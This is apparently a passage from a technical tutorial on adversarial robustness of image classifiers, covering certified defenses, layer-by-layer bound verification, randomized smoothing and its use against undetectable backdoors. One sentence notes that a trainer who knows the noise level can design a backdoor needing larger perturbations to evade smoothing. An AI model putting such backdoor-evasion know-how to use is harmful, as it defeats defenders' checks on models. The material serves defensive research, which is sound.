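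Accidental hiding is the more relevant possibility for researchers who train and test their own models. Garg and colleagues left open whether it can happen in image classification, and past attacks give little sign of it. Attackers broke the defenses described in earlier sections with ordinary amounts of computation, without solving any problem that cryptographers consider hard. For small binarized networks, a solver found adversarial examples that PGD missed. The theorems also describe how the difficulty grows with the size of the input, so they don't show how much computation it takes to attack a particular network.

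### Proving that no adversarial example exists

Certified defenses prove that no adversarial example exists within a stated perturbation budget, so they do not rely on computational hardness to hide one. The proof holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power or a trainer with a secret key.

In the earlier linear example with 3,072 inputs, a budget of 8/255 could shift the score by at most 0.96, which proves that no attack within that budget can change the label of an image whose score is above 0.96. For a deep network, a verifier can calculate the range of values that each layer could produce, layer by layer, but these ranges are often too wide. If two units both equal $x$, which lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero, but a verifier that treats the two ranges separately allows anything from −2 to 2. A verifier can therefore fail to certify an image that has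 no adversarial example, so the share of images correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

Randomized smoothing works without examining the network. The defender adds noise to the input many times and averages the outputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the averages for two inputs at a 2-norm distance $r$ differ by at most

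$$2\Big(2\Phi\big(\tfrac{r}{2\sigma}\big)-1\Big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. When $r$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, the limit is 0.08. It holds for any function, including one with a hidden signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues proposed this kind of averaging as protection against backdoors they had shown to be undetectable. In practice, the defender estimates the average from a limited number of noisy copies, which adds some error.

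The protection only covers changes up to the chosen distance, so a trainer who knows $\sigma$ can design a backdoor that needs larger ones. Increasing $\sigma$ makes the model less accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove an entire backdoor without detecting it, depending on how the correct labels are related to the inputs.

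Certificates are also only as realistic as the norm bound they cover. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. Garg and colleagues suggested certifying robustness against only efficient attackers, which might allow stronger guarantees for existing defenses. Their converse theorem implies that any such extra guarantee would depend on an unproven assumption that some problem is hard.
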